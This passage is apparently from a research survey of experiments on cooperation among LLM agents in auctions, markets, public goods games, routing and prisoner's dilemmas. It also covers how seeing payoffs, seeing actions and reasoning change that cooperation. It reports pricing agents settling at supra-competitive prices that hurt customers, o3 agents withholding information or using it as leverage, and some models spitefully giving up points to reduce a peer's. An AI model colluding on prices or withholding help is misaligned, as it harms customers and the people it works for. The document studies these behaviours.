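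Agents prompted to cooperate were told that everyone gains if all agents lower their bids by the same factor. They were also advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. The agents lowered their bids and ended up close to the best joint outcome. One agent bid 0.1 against 0.2 and earned 0.57, then kept its bid at 0.1 for the next round to encourage the other agent to lower its bid. If the other agent bid 0.2 again, raising its own bid to 0.43 would have earned it about 0.94 that round.

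When prompted to maximize only the current round's payoff, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. When prompted to maximize their total payoff over several rounds, but given no advice on cooperating, they changed their actions slowly and the outcome depended on where they started. The agents could not see each other's payoffs in any of the three cases, so the differences came from the instructions.

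To describe this behavior, Yao and colleagues fitted a payoff function that each agent appeared to be maximizing:

*V*ᵢ = *π*ᵢ + *θ*ᵢ Σ *π̂*ᵢⱼ − (*γ*ᵢ/2) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

Here *π*ᵢ is agent *i*'s own payoff, *π̂*ᵢⱼ is its estimate of agent *j*'s payoff, and *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are their actions. Both sums run over the other agents. The weight *θ*ᵢ is 0 for an agent that considers only its own payoff and 1 for an agent that values everyone's payoffs equally. The weight *γ*ᵢ measures how strongly an agent prefers its action to be close to the others'.

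In its written reasoning, each agent assumed that the others valued the outcome as it did and used its own formula to estimate their payoffs. This assumption was correct when the agents were identical, so hiding the payoffs did them little harm.

The second game was a Cournot market in which each of two agents earned its output times (15 − total output). Both started at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units and reached the best joint outcome in five rounds. These are some of the combinations along that path:

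| Agent 1's output | Agent 2's output | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| 3.75 | 4 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 56.2 |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 56.3 |

Agent 1 cut its output first, which lost it a point, and the other agent then cut its output too. If *γ* is 0, the fitted weight is *θ*₁ = (15 − 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*x*₂. This gives a weight of 0.4 when *x*₁ is 4 and *x*₂ is 5, and a weight of 1 when both are 3.75.

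*θ* describes how an agent acted, but an agent could act the same way because it expects to benefit later. The fit also has to estimate two weights from one action per round, so it relies on assumptions about one of them. When the researchers made the rival raise its output to 5.625, the agent responded with 5 units. Producing 4.69 would have earned it the most that round, so it gave up some payoff to punish the rival. When the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

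In another run, the fitted *θ* dropped to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in the final round, when the agent played its exact best response. Yao and colleagues describe this as altruism that fades near the end. The drop also fits an agent that cooperates only while cooperation can still influence the other player. An agent that valued the other's payoff would have had the same reason to cooperate in the final round as in earlier ones.

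Yao and colleagues also made the agents' valuations unequal. The agents still chose similar actions when the difference was small, but switched abruptly to playing close to their best responses when it was large. An agent that assumes others are like itself will misjudge their payoffs in such a game, so showing it the true valuations might help it cooperate. But a large difference also makes equal outputs worse for one side, and the researchers never revealed the true valuations to see whether cooperation would recover.

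Yao and colleagues did vary how much agents learned about one another's actions. In groups of more than two, agents cooperated if they could see every individual action and the number of opponents. If they saw only aggregate information, they acted erratically and did not reach efficient outcomes. An agent's payoff in these games depends only on its own action and the total, so the aggregate is enough to calculate its best response. Yao and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the models care about fairness. A simpler possibility is that an agent who sees only the total can't tell who cooperated, how much each opponent earned or what an equal share would be.

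### Sellers that had no advice to cooperate

Keppo and colleagues tested pricing agents without advising them to cooperate. Two sellers, both using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. Each knew its own cost and saw its own past prices, sales and profits, and the other seller's past prices. They didn't know how prices determined sales, so they couldn't calculate a payoff table.

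The researchers told some sellers to value future profits almost as much as current ones. Over ten runs, two such sellers settled at an average price of $1.80. The Nash equilibrium price for a single round was $1.47, and $1.92 would have maximized their joint profit. Two sellers told to value only the current round's profit settled at $1.47. In this market, LLM agents learned to play a one-round equilibrium without a payoff table, and more patient agents reached higher prices, which benefited both sellers but hurt their customers.

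High prices alone don't prove that sellers are cooperating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews evidence that simple learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level using only their own payoff history. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers who estimate demand with the wrong model can also reach such prices, without any threat of punishment. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, however, the impatient sellers also had to learn about demand from experience, and they priced competitively, so mistakes about demand are unlikely to explain the whole difference between patient and impatient sellers. The patient sellers' written reasoning also often mentioned avoiding a price war.

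When one of two patient sellers could not see the other's past prices, the average price fell to $1.58, only 7% above the equilibrium. The threat of retaliation is weaker if a defection can go unnoticed. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, the weight a player must put on the next round for cooperation to be sustained becomes (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *C* + *r*(*C* − *P*)), where *r* is the probability that the other player detects a defection. With the payoffs from Kang's prisoner's dilemma, this weight rises from 40% if detection is certain to 57% if half of defections go unnoticed. A seller that can't see its rival's price has to infer a price cut from its own sales, without knowing how prices affect sales.

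## Seeing other agents' past actions instead of their payoffs

Seeing others' actions supported cooperation among the patient sellers studied by Keppo and colleagues. It also supported cooperation among the people in Fiala and Suetens's meta-study, who cooperated less when they saw each other's earnings. Other experiments with LLM agents don't all fit this pattern. In one of the largest, agents that could see all of each other's past actions contributed less than half as much to a public good as agents that saw only the group's total.

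### Six games, with and without links between agents

Ilami and Heydari tested groups of ten agents. By default, each agent sees only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as the group's total contribution. After the first round, the researchers add one-way links, each of which lets one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. They add at most 90 links, which is enough for every agent to see what each of the other nine did. The agents can't send messages.

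The researchers ran each of six games 12 times with each of seven different numbers of links. They also tested different ways to arrange and time the links, bringing the total to 1,080 runs. The table gives the group's total payoff over a run, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In the sum-guessing game, payoffs are negative because they measure how far the group was from its target.

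| Game | What the group needs | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agents pay to try an unknown option, which turns out to be better | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | Ten guesses add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | All ten join a hunt instead of taking a smaller, safe reward | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Everyone contributes | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | Contributions reach a hidden threshold early | 3,628 | 2,793 |
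| Crowded bar | Six agents go to the bar and four stay home | 192 | 125 |

In the first three games, what attracts each agent also tends to benefit the group. More links raised the group's payoff in the discovery and sum-guessing games and made no statistically clear difference in the stag hunt. In the other three games, an agent can gain at the group's expense, and more links lowered the group's payoff. These overall trends were uneven. In the threshold game, for example, the payoff fell to 3,057 with 40 links, rose to 3,572 with 70 and then fell again.

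There were only six games, three of each type, so a split this clean would occur one time in 20 even if the trend had nothing to do with the type of game. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information had room to make a difference, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other versions of the games.

In the public goods game, each agent receives 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 5 to the group as a whole. The payoffs imply that agents contributed about 13 tokens per round without links, 12 with 25 links, 7 with 70 links and 6 with all 90.

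An agent could calculate the others' earnings from the contributions it sees, but a small model may not. Ilami and Heydari never displayed the earnings, so their results can't show whether displaying them would have reduced contributions further.

A lower payoff doesn't always mean less cooperation in the other two games. In the threshold game, the reward continues once the group has unlocked it, so later contributions are wasted, and a group can earn less by contributing too little early or too much late. In the bar game, going earns 10 if at most six agents attend and −2 if more do, while staying home earns 1. With all 90 links, the groups earned slightly less than the 128 they would have made if everyone had always stayed home. Agents tended to avoid what they had just seen others do, and if many of them react to the same crowded night by staying home, they leave the bar too empty.

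### What imitation can explain

Ilami and Heydari attribute the results mainly to imitation. In their simplified model, an agent combines its own last action, the actions it sees and a pull toward a target that comes from the group feedback:

next action = (1 − *κ* − *η*) × own last action + *κ* × average observed action + *η* × target

Here *κ* is the strength of imitation and *η* is the strength of the feedback. If *κ* is 0.4 and *η* is 0, an agent that contributed 15 tokens and saw others contribute 5 on average will contribute 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 tokens next. More links between agents spread whatever behavior is common in the group, which helps when agents need to agree on something but hurts when free-riding becomes common.

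The researchers looked for imitation in the records by comparing how each agent responded to the agents it could see and to those it could not. In the public goods game, an agent raised its contribution by about 0.38 tokens for each extra token that the observed agents had contributed on average, and it hardly responded to the unobserved agents. In every game except the bar game, agents moved toward the actions they saw.

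Averaging alone can't explain why contributions fell, however. If every agent moves 40% of the way toward the average of the other nine, the low contributors' increases equal the high contributors' decreases in total, and the group's average stays the same. Something else must have lowered it. Agents may, for example, copy free-riders more readily than generous contributors, but the test can't show whether they do because it used only the average of what each agent saw. Ilami and Heydari accept that observation could in principle spread cooperation instead, and present the decline as a finding about these agents.

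The effect also depended on who could see whom. The researchers compared four arrangements of 40 links. Groups whose links ran through a few well-connected agents contributed about 12 tokens per round, close to the level without links, while groups split into two clusters joined by a bridge contributed about 7. The clustered arrangement was also the worst of the four in the threshold and bar games. The researchers suspect that low contributions become entrenched within each cluster, but the arrangements differed in several ways.

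These results all come from one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt required an action followed by an explanation of at most 12 words, so the model had no room to reason before choosing. A model that reasons before choosing might imitate less. Ilami and Heydari say their results need direct testing on other models.

### Agents that contribute more in public

*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that agents contributed more to a single-round public goods game when they announced their contributions openly. Four GPT-4o mini agents had $20 each, and every dollar in the pot returned $0.40 to each of them. In the private version, the agents went one at a time to a separate room and told a moderator how much they would contribute. In the open version, they said the amount where the others could hear. They contributed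 about 35% of their money in private and about 60% in the open.

The researchers ran only five games of each version. Their significance test (*p* = 0.016) seems to treat all 40 agents as independent, although agents who hear each other are not independent. The effect is in the same direction as the 6-point increase that Fiala and Suetens found among people, but about four times as large.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups of ten for ten rounds. Some groups saw each member's contribution, while others saw only the average. Each agent began with 10 tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to contribute. The game tripled the pool and split it equally, and agents carried their wealth into the next round. Two thirds of the groups included one or two bots that always contributed everything.

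Without bots or public feedback, contributions started at around 55% of wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. Public feedback added 3.1 points per round, which offset the decline. The statistical model uses DeepSeek-V3 as its reference and lets all the conditions interact, so the offset may differ for the other two models. The estimate also seems to apply to groups without bots, in which case the decline stopped for some reason other than the sight of a perfectly generous member.

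GPT-4.1 reacted most strongly to being in public when its group also included two bots. In that condition it tended to contribute a larger share than it expected from others. After the tenth round, the researchers moved every agent to a single-round game with nine strangers and no bots. GPT-4.1 generally contributed little there, but it contributed more if it had come from a public group with two bots. Hu and colleagues interpret its behavior as an attempt to win approval rather than a change in values, though the prompts did not test that motive directly.

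### Why the results point in opposite directions

The three experiments differ in many ways:

| | Ilami and Heydari | Sreedhar and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Size and length | 10 agents, 20 rounds | 4 agents, 1 round | 10 agents, 10 rounds |
| What a token returns to its contributor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
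| What a token returns to the group | 5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Less visibility | Group total | No contributions before the end | Group average |
| More visibility | Past contributions of some or all others | Contributions announced so far this round | Past contributions of all members |
| Effect of more visibility | Contributions fall | Contributions rise | Contributions stop falling |

Group size probably doesn't explain the difference, since two experiments with ten agents gave opposite results. The return on a token doesn't fit either, because agents lost the least by contributing, and the group gained the most, in the experiment where seeing others' past actions reduced cooperation.

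A more promising difference is whether agents knew that others could see their actions. Ilami and Heydari told their agents that they "privately contribute" and showed each agent the actions of those it could see, but did not say who could see its own. Agents in the other two experiments could infer that everyone would learn what they had contributed, which gave them a reason to protect their reputation or set an example. Ilami and Heydari's linked agents mostly lacked that reason. Sreedhar and colleagues could have checked this explanation with the contributions of the first player, who hears nobody but knows that others are listening, but they report only averages across players.

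Wealth carried over between rounds in Hu and colleagues' game, which may also matter. Suppose everyone contributes half of their wealth each round, and one agent contributes an extra token. After that round, the agent has 0.7 tokens less than if it had not contributed the extra token, but the other nine together have 2.7 more, and they put half of that into the next pool. The agent is only 0.05 tokens behind after the next round and 0.58 ahead after the one following. Contributing can therefore leave an agent better off, as long as others keep contributing and the game goes on. In the game with links, agents received 20 new tokens each round, so a contribution could benefit the contributor later only by changing what others did. Ilami and Heydari's reasoning suggests that visibility should do less harm when private and group interests are closer together.

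The models may respond differently. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, nine open-weight models cooperated at widely different rates although they played the same game with the same kind of information. Modified versions of a model also behaved differently from the original. The experiment did not vary what agents could see, so it shows that the choice of model can change the level of cooperation but does not show that it can reverse the effect of visibility.

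Even within one model, the information agents see about past actions can raise or lower cooperation. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) always showed Llama 3 70B the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but varied what it was told about past behavior. When the model was given only the last round's outcome, it cooperated in all 100 trials after mutual cooperation, in 49% of trials after mutual defection, and never after a round in which only one side had cooperated.

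The researchers then also told the model how often the agent and its neighbors had cooperated. If the neighbors had rarely cooperated, the model always defected, even when the last round had been mutual cooperation. If they had often cooperated, it cooperated after mutual defection in 68% to 100% of trials, depending on its own record. Information about behavior therefore spread whichever choice was already common in a neighborhood. To make use of this effect, Chen and colleagues trained a separate program to choose how much each agent learned about others' behavior. Groups managed by the program cooperated more than groups under the fixed rules the team tried.

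### Drivers who see where everyone else went

Most of the experiments above compare showing agents individual actions with showing them a summary of those actions. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) also tested agents that saw only their own past choices. In the experiment, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a road network for 40 rounds.

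The first network has two routes from start to finish. Each costs 210 points plus 10 for every driver who takes it. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone pays 300. The second network adds a free bridge that lets drivers combine the congested parts of both routes and avoid the fixed charges. If nine drivers are on each original route and one of them switches to the bridge, that driver pays 90 + 100 = 190 instead of 300. But if all 18 use the bridge, each pays 180 + 180 = 360.

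Nevertheless, the only Nash equilibrium in which drivers don't choose at random is for all 18 to use the bridge. A driver who switched to one of the original routes would lose 390 points. As in the prisoner's dilemma, when all the players follow their own interest, each ends up worse off, here by 60 points.

The researchers tested eight ways of describing the past, using every combination of three choices. An agent saw either how many drivers had taken each route or only its own route. It saw either its own payoff or its regret, measured against the best route in that round. And it received either the full chat history, including its own earlier reasoning, or a short summary of each round. The table gives the average number of drivers on the bridge, where 18 is the equilibrium:

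| | Everyone's choices | Own choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, payoff | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Full history, regret | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary, payoff | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Summary, regret | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Play moved closer to equilibrium every time the format switched from showing everyone's choices to showing only the agent's own, from payoffs to regret, or from the full history to a summary. In an earlier experiment with human drivers on the same network, an average of 14.8 took the bridge. None of the eight formats listed other drivers' payoffs, although an agent that knew how many drivers had taken each route could calculate them.

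Because the equilibrium is bad for the group, agents that saw less of each other's behavior were also further from the cooperative outcome. The agents who saw everyone's choices were not necessarily cooperating, though. They switched routes more often in both networks, and in their written reasoning they sometimes correctly predicted where the crowd would go and then chose the same route. Yao and colleagues saw similarly erratic play when agents knew only aggregate behavior, and the drivers here also saw only totals, not who had taken which route.

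In the first network, the equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, so drivers lose points when play is unstable. With full histories, only about 15% of drivers were on the less crowded route, a split at which the average driver would lose about 344 points. With summaries, about 40% were on that route, and the average loss would be about 304 points. Switching from full histories to summaries therefore helped agents coordinate in the first network, but it led them to the equilibrium in the second network too, where that outcome is bad for the group.

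Regret had its clearest effect in the second network, where the bridge is never worse for a driver than the alternatives. An agent sees a regret of zero whenever it takes the bridge, and sees exactly how much it gave up when it takes another route. Regret is information about an agent's own untried options. Information of this kind also reduced cooperation among the people in Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea's experiment. GPT-4o is an older model, and a newer one might calculate its regret from the route counts without help.

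### Hiding earnings when helping is free

One test in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) hid other agents' earnings. Ten copies of a model work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, many of which other agents hold. Completing a task earns the agent $10,000. Sending information costs and earns the sender nothing, and the sender keeps its copy.

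The researchers prompted every agent to maximize the company's total revenue and to cooperate. This was not a social dilemma, because no agent could gain by withholding information. By default, every agent saw a Revenue Board that listed what each of the ten had earned so far. In the limited visibility condition, the researchers removed the board. The table shows the average number of tasks that each group completed in five runs. A program that always requested, shared and submitted as soon as possible completed 204.

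| Model | Board visible | Limited visibility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 25.2 | +114% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 117.1 | +49% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 133.0 | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 118.0 | +26% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 42.0 | +22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 64.4 | +4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 161.8 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 112.2 | −15% |

Hiding the board seems to have helped several models that did poorly when they could see it. The changes for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini models are small relative to the variation between runs. The gains of GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are also less certain than they look, because other tables in the paper give much wider margins of error for the same baseline. GPT-4.1 mini more than doubled its output, but only to 12% of the program's.

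Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparing revenues made some models competitive, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have used the board to follow the group's progress. But limited visibility removed more than the board. It also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, so an agent that had decided to bargain for information would no longer see that plan in later rounds. The improvement could therefore have come from losing the old plan or from a shorter prompt. The researchers did not test removing the board alone.

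The results for o3 suggest that rivalry over revenue was not its main problem. Its groups completed 95% of the program's total when the system automatically answered every request for information, but only 15% when the system made the requests and agents decided whether to answer. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned behavior such as withholding information or using it as leverage. Limited visibility raised its output from 34 tasks to 42, while paying senders $1,000 for each piece they shared raised it to 100.

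When revenues were hidden, GPT-5 mini's response rate to requests rose from 45% to 58%. The rate fell from 60% to 51% for o3 and from 52% to 45% for DeepSeek-R1, yet both completed more tasks. Less competition and greater willingness to share therefore don't readily explain these two models' higher output.

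## Competing explanations for the shifts

In trade and auctions, the simplest explanation for the losses under full disclosure is that agents used the other side's exact values to bargain for more. When agents can see past rounds, copying high earners or observed actions may explain some results. But neither explains why a payoff table would change an agent's choice before anyone has played, when the agent doesn't need the table to find its best response.

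At least five other explanations are possible. A payoff table may lead a model to calculate when it would otherwise have cooperated by default. The model may give weight to what others earn, or it may fail to use the information it has. It may also respond to how the numbers look, or to something else that changed in the prompt.

The most direct tests of these explanations varied something other than payoff visibility, such as how long a model reasoned. These tests can show that a mechanism operates in LLMs, but not that it caused a particular shift in cooperation.

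### Calculation that displaces cooperative habits

Some models cooperate in a social dilemma when they answer immediately. A payoff table may lead them to work out what each action earns, find that defecting earns more, and switch. If this explains the shift, models should cooperate less when they reason more, and a payoff table should have little effect on a model that would have worked out its incentives without one.

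Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the effect of reasoning on GPT-4o. Four players each had 100 points and chose whether to put all of them into a pool, which the game doubled and divided equally. A contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 of 100 when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider before submitting its answer also cut contributions by more than half.

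The researchers then compared models that reason before they answer with similar models that do not. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it:

| Models compared | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
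| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek pairs each consist of two separate models, which may differ in other parts of their training. The Qwen and Claude rows each compare a single model with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning ended cooperation in Qwen3-30B but hardly changed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

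In a ten-round version of the public goods game, every agent saw all the players' past choices and earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept cooperating, so visible earnings were not enough to stop them. Their total payoff averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. However, GPT-4o's contributions fell over time when some of the other players were o1 agents.

More reasoning can go with either less or more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a 15-round public goods game with seven agents, who could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens per round, o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason before it answers, contributed 18.7. But o3-mini contributed more when set to reason longer: 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at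 high. Its agents also became more divided. At high effort, they contributed at least 15 tokens about two thirds of the time and at most 5 tokens about 30% of the time. They earned less than at low effort, probably because they punished each other more, which costs the punisher one token and the target three.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each agent could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The researchers then repeated the experiment without written reasoning. With 80 past rounds visible, models cooperated less with reasoning than without it in 17 combinations, more in 4 and equally in 7. Many of these differences were small, but in a trust game Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning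 and 7% with it. In the prisoner's dilemma with no history, all seven models cooperated less when they reasoned. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 99.9% of the time without reasoning and 2.7% with it.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on the same model in the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. A model can therefore defect by habit when it does not reason, in which case reasoning may increase cooperation.

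The effect also depends on whether the model considers future rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 300 by defecting against a cooperator, 200 from mutual cooperation and 100 from mutual defection. Here the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and the prompt set it at 99%. An agent that can see its partner's past moves and considers the whole game therefore has good reason to cooperate, while one that considers only the current round will defect.

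Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

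In all three studies, the models knew the payoffs whether or not they reasoned. The results support the link from calculation to defection in many models, but they don't show that a payoff table starts the calculation.

### Agents that care about others' payoffs

An agent that values each of the other player's points at *w* times one of its own is altruistic if *w* is positive and self-interested if it is 0. If *w* is negative, the agent is envious and will give up points to reduce the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its choice depends on *w* as follows:

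| Other player's choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Agent cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 + 0*w* | *w* ≥ 2/3 |
| Defects | 0 + 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* ≥ 1/4 |

Cooperating with a defector requires less altruism because the agent gives up 1 point and the other player gains 4. When the other player cooperates, the agent gives up 2 points by cooperating and the other player gains 3. If the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, it needs a *w* of at least (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*) to cooperate. When *p* is 1/2, the minimum is 3/7.

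Showing the other player's payoffs can lead an altruist to cooperate if it had underestimated how much that player would benefit. An envious agent that already knows its own payoffs won't change its choice, because envy and self-interest both lead to defection in this game.

Seeing the other player's payoffs matters more to envious agents in games where cooperating can earn them more than defecting. Suppose the temptation payoff is 2 instead of 5 for both players. An agent that expects the other to cooperate and sees only its own payoffs will cooperate, because 3 is more than 2. If it also sees that the other player would get 3 from its cooperation and 0 from its defection, it compares 3 + 3*w* for cooperating with 2 for defecting, where *w* is the weight it gives the other player's payoff. It defects if *w* is below −1/3.

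*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) tested eight models for such preferences. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and a peer. In one version, the options included 5 points for itself and 7 for the peer, and 4 for itself and 2 for the peer. A self-interested or altruistic agent would choose 5 and 7. Choosing 4 and 2 implies that 4 + 2*w* is at least 5 + 7*w*, so *w*, the weight on the peer's points, is −0.2 or lower.

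Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Small-3.2 consistently chose 4 points for themselves and 2 for the other model over 5 for themselves and 7 for the other. GPT-5 mini varied its choices, and it explained choosing 4 and 2 by saying that 5 and 7 would leave it behind the other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defended the choice as ethical because both sides gained points, and the researchers describe Mistral-Small's behavior as cooperative. Yet 5 and 7 would have given both sides more, with a total of 12 points instead of 6.

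In another version, Llama-4-Maverick gave up some of its own points to impose large losses on its peer. For example, choosing 2 points for itself and −2 for the peer over 4 and 1 would imply a weight *w* of −2/3 or lower on the peer's payoff. Grok-3-mini mostly put its own points first.

These choices may reflect the prompt more than a stable preference. The prompt described an evaluation, and the researchers then told each model whether it was ahead or behind. They also showed the peer's points in every condition. A model that saw only its own points would probably choose 5 points over 4, but the researchers didn't test this.

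Instructions can also leave little room for altruism. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models to maximize their own points in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Although the models could see both players' payoffs, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. An agent with a *w* above 1/2 would have cooperated, whatever it expected the other player to do. In further tests, the models' written reasoning often mentioned their own payoff but rarely the total.

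A constant weight *w* on others' payoffs also can't explain the fairly even prices that some models agreed on after several messages. A price only divides a fixed gain, so an agent with *w* below 1 would want all of it, and an agent with *w* above 1 would want to give it all away. A preference for equality would fit those results better.

### Agents that fail to use what they know

An agent may have all the payoffs in its prompt and still not find or choose its best response. If such errors explain the shifts, agents should do worse with larger tables and better when the calculation is done for them. In a game with two actions, random errors should also push cooperation toward 50%, lowering it if it was above that and raising it if it was below.

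In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied such failures in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-player games with two actions per player, and the prompt listed both players' payoffs and all past actions. The opponent chose its actions with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer.

The researchers measured what a model had inferred and whether it used the inference:

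1. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the language model's internal activity just before it chose an action.
2. They calculated the best response to those probabilities.
3. They compared the expected payoff from that response with the expected payoff from the model's own play.

The calculated response did better in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over the model's own play, which was only about a third of the way from random to optimal. The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated in words. Part of the problem was that they preferred certain action labels, such as A over B.

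When the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their actions but did not consistently earn more. This suggests that telling an agent a useful fact about another player can change the agent's behavior without improving it. However, the prompt asked for a single-letter answer, which left no room for written reasoning.

In a further test, models had to work out which of two types their opponent was. The probe could identify the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models when the prompt stated how each type played, but accuracy dropped, sometimes almost to chance, when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs. Seeing another player's payoffs can help an agent predict that player only if the agent can work out from them what the player will do, and these models seem to have found that hard.

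But the larger models chose the best response most often in this condition. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the opponent's past actions and the listed payoffs, without identifying its type. Models that have difficulty interpreting another player's payoffs can therefore still play well.

Each of these tables contained only eight payoffs, so the experiments can't show whether larger tables cause more mistakes. Kang's experiment indirectly supports the prediction about outside help, since the same model cooperated far more when a program did the calculations.

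### The form of the numbers

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged. It also doesn't change the choices of an agent that puts a constant weight *w* on others' payoffs. If the multiplier is *λ*, the agent compares 3*λ* + 3*λw* with 5*λ*, and *λ* cancels out. A change in behavior after rescaling is therefore evidence that the form of the numbers matters.

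Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000. Copies of the same model played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The payoffs were penalties that agents had to minimize. Before scaling, each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales:

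| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

Most of the large changes occurred at small scales. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny fractions and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary whole numbers.

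One objection is that agents may have reasons to cooperate that don't grow with the payoffs. If cooperating has a fixed value *k* to an agent, it will cooperate with a cooperator only if *k* is at least 2*λ*, the penalty it would avoid by defecting. Such an agent should cooperate less as the stakes rise. Qwen3 cooperated slightly less, but Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more.

Scale also changed the effect of personas, descriptions in the prompt of who an agent is and what it cares about. Han and colleagues told some agents they were cooperative and others they were selfish. At multipliers of 0.25 and above, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 21 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with the selfish one. At 0.1 and below, it lowered cooperation by 22 points in Haiku and 46 in Flash-Lite. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the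 selfish persona at both small and large scales. The researchers don't identify the cause, and the experiment can't separate the effect of small values from that of decimal notation.

Kundu and colleagues found much less sensitivity to scale. In their main experiment, they told each agent how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. Suppose an agent takes a similarity score of 60% to mean a 60% chance that the other agent will make the same choice it does, and a 40% chance that the other will defect regardless. Cooperating then earns an average of 1.2 (60% of 2), and defecting earns 1. The agent should therefore cooperate if the score is above 50%.

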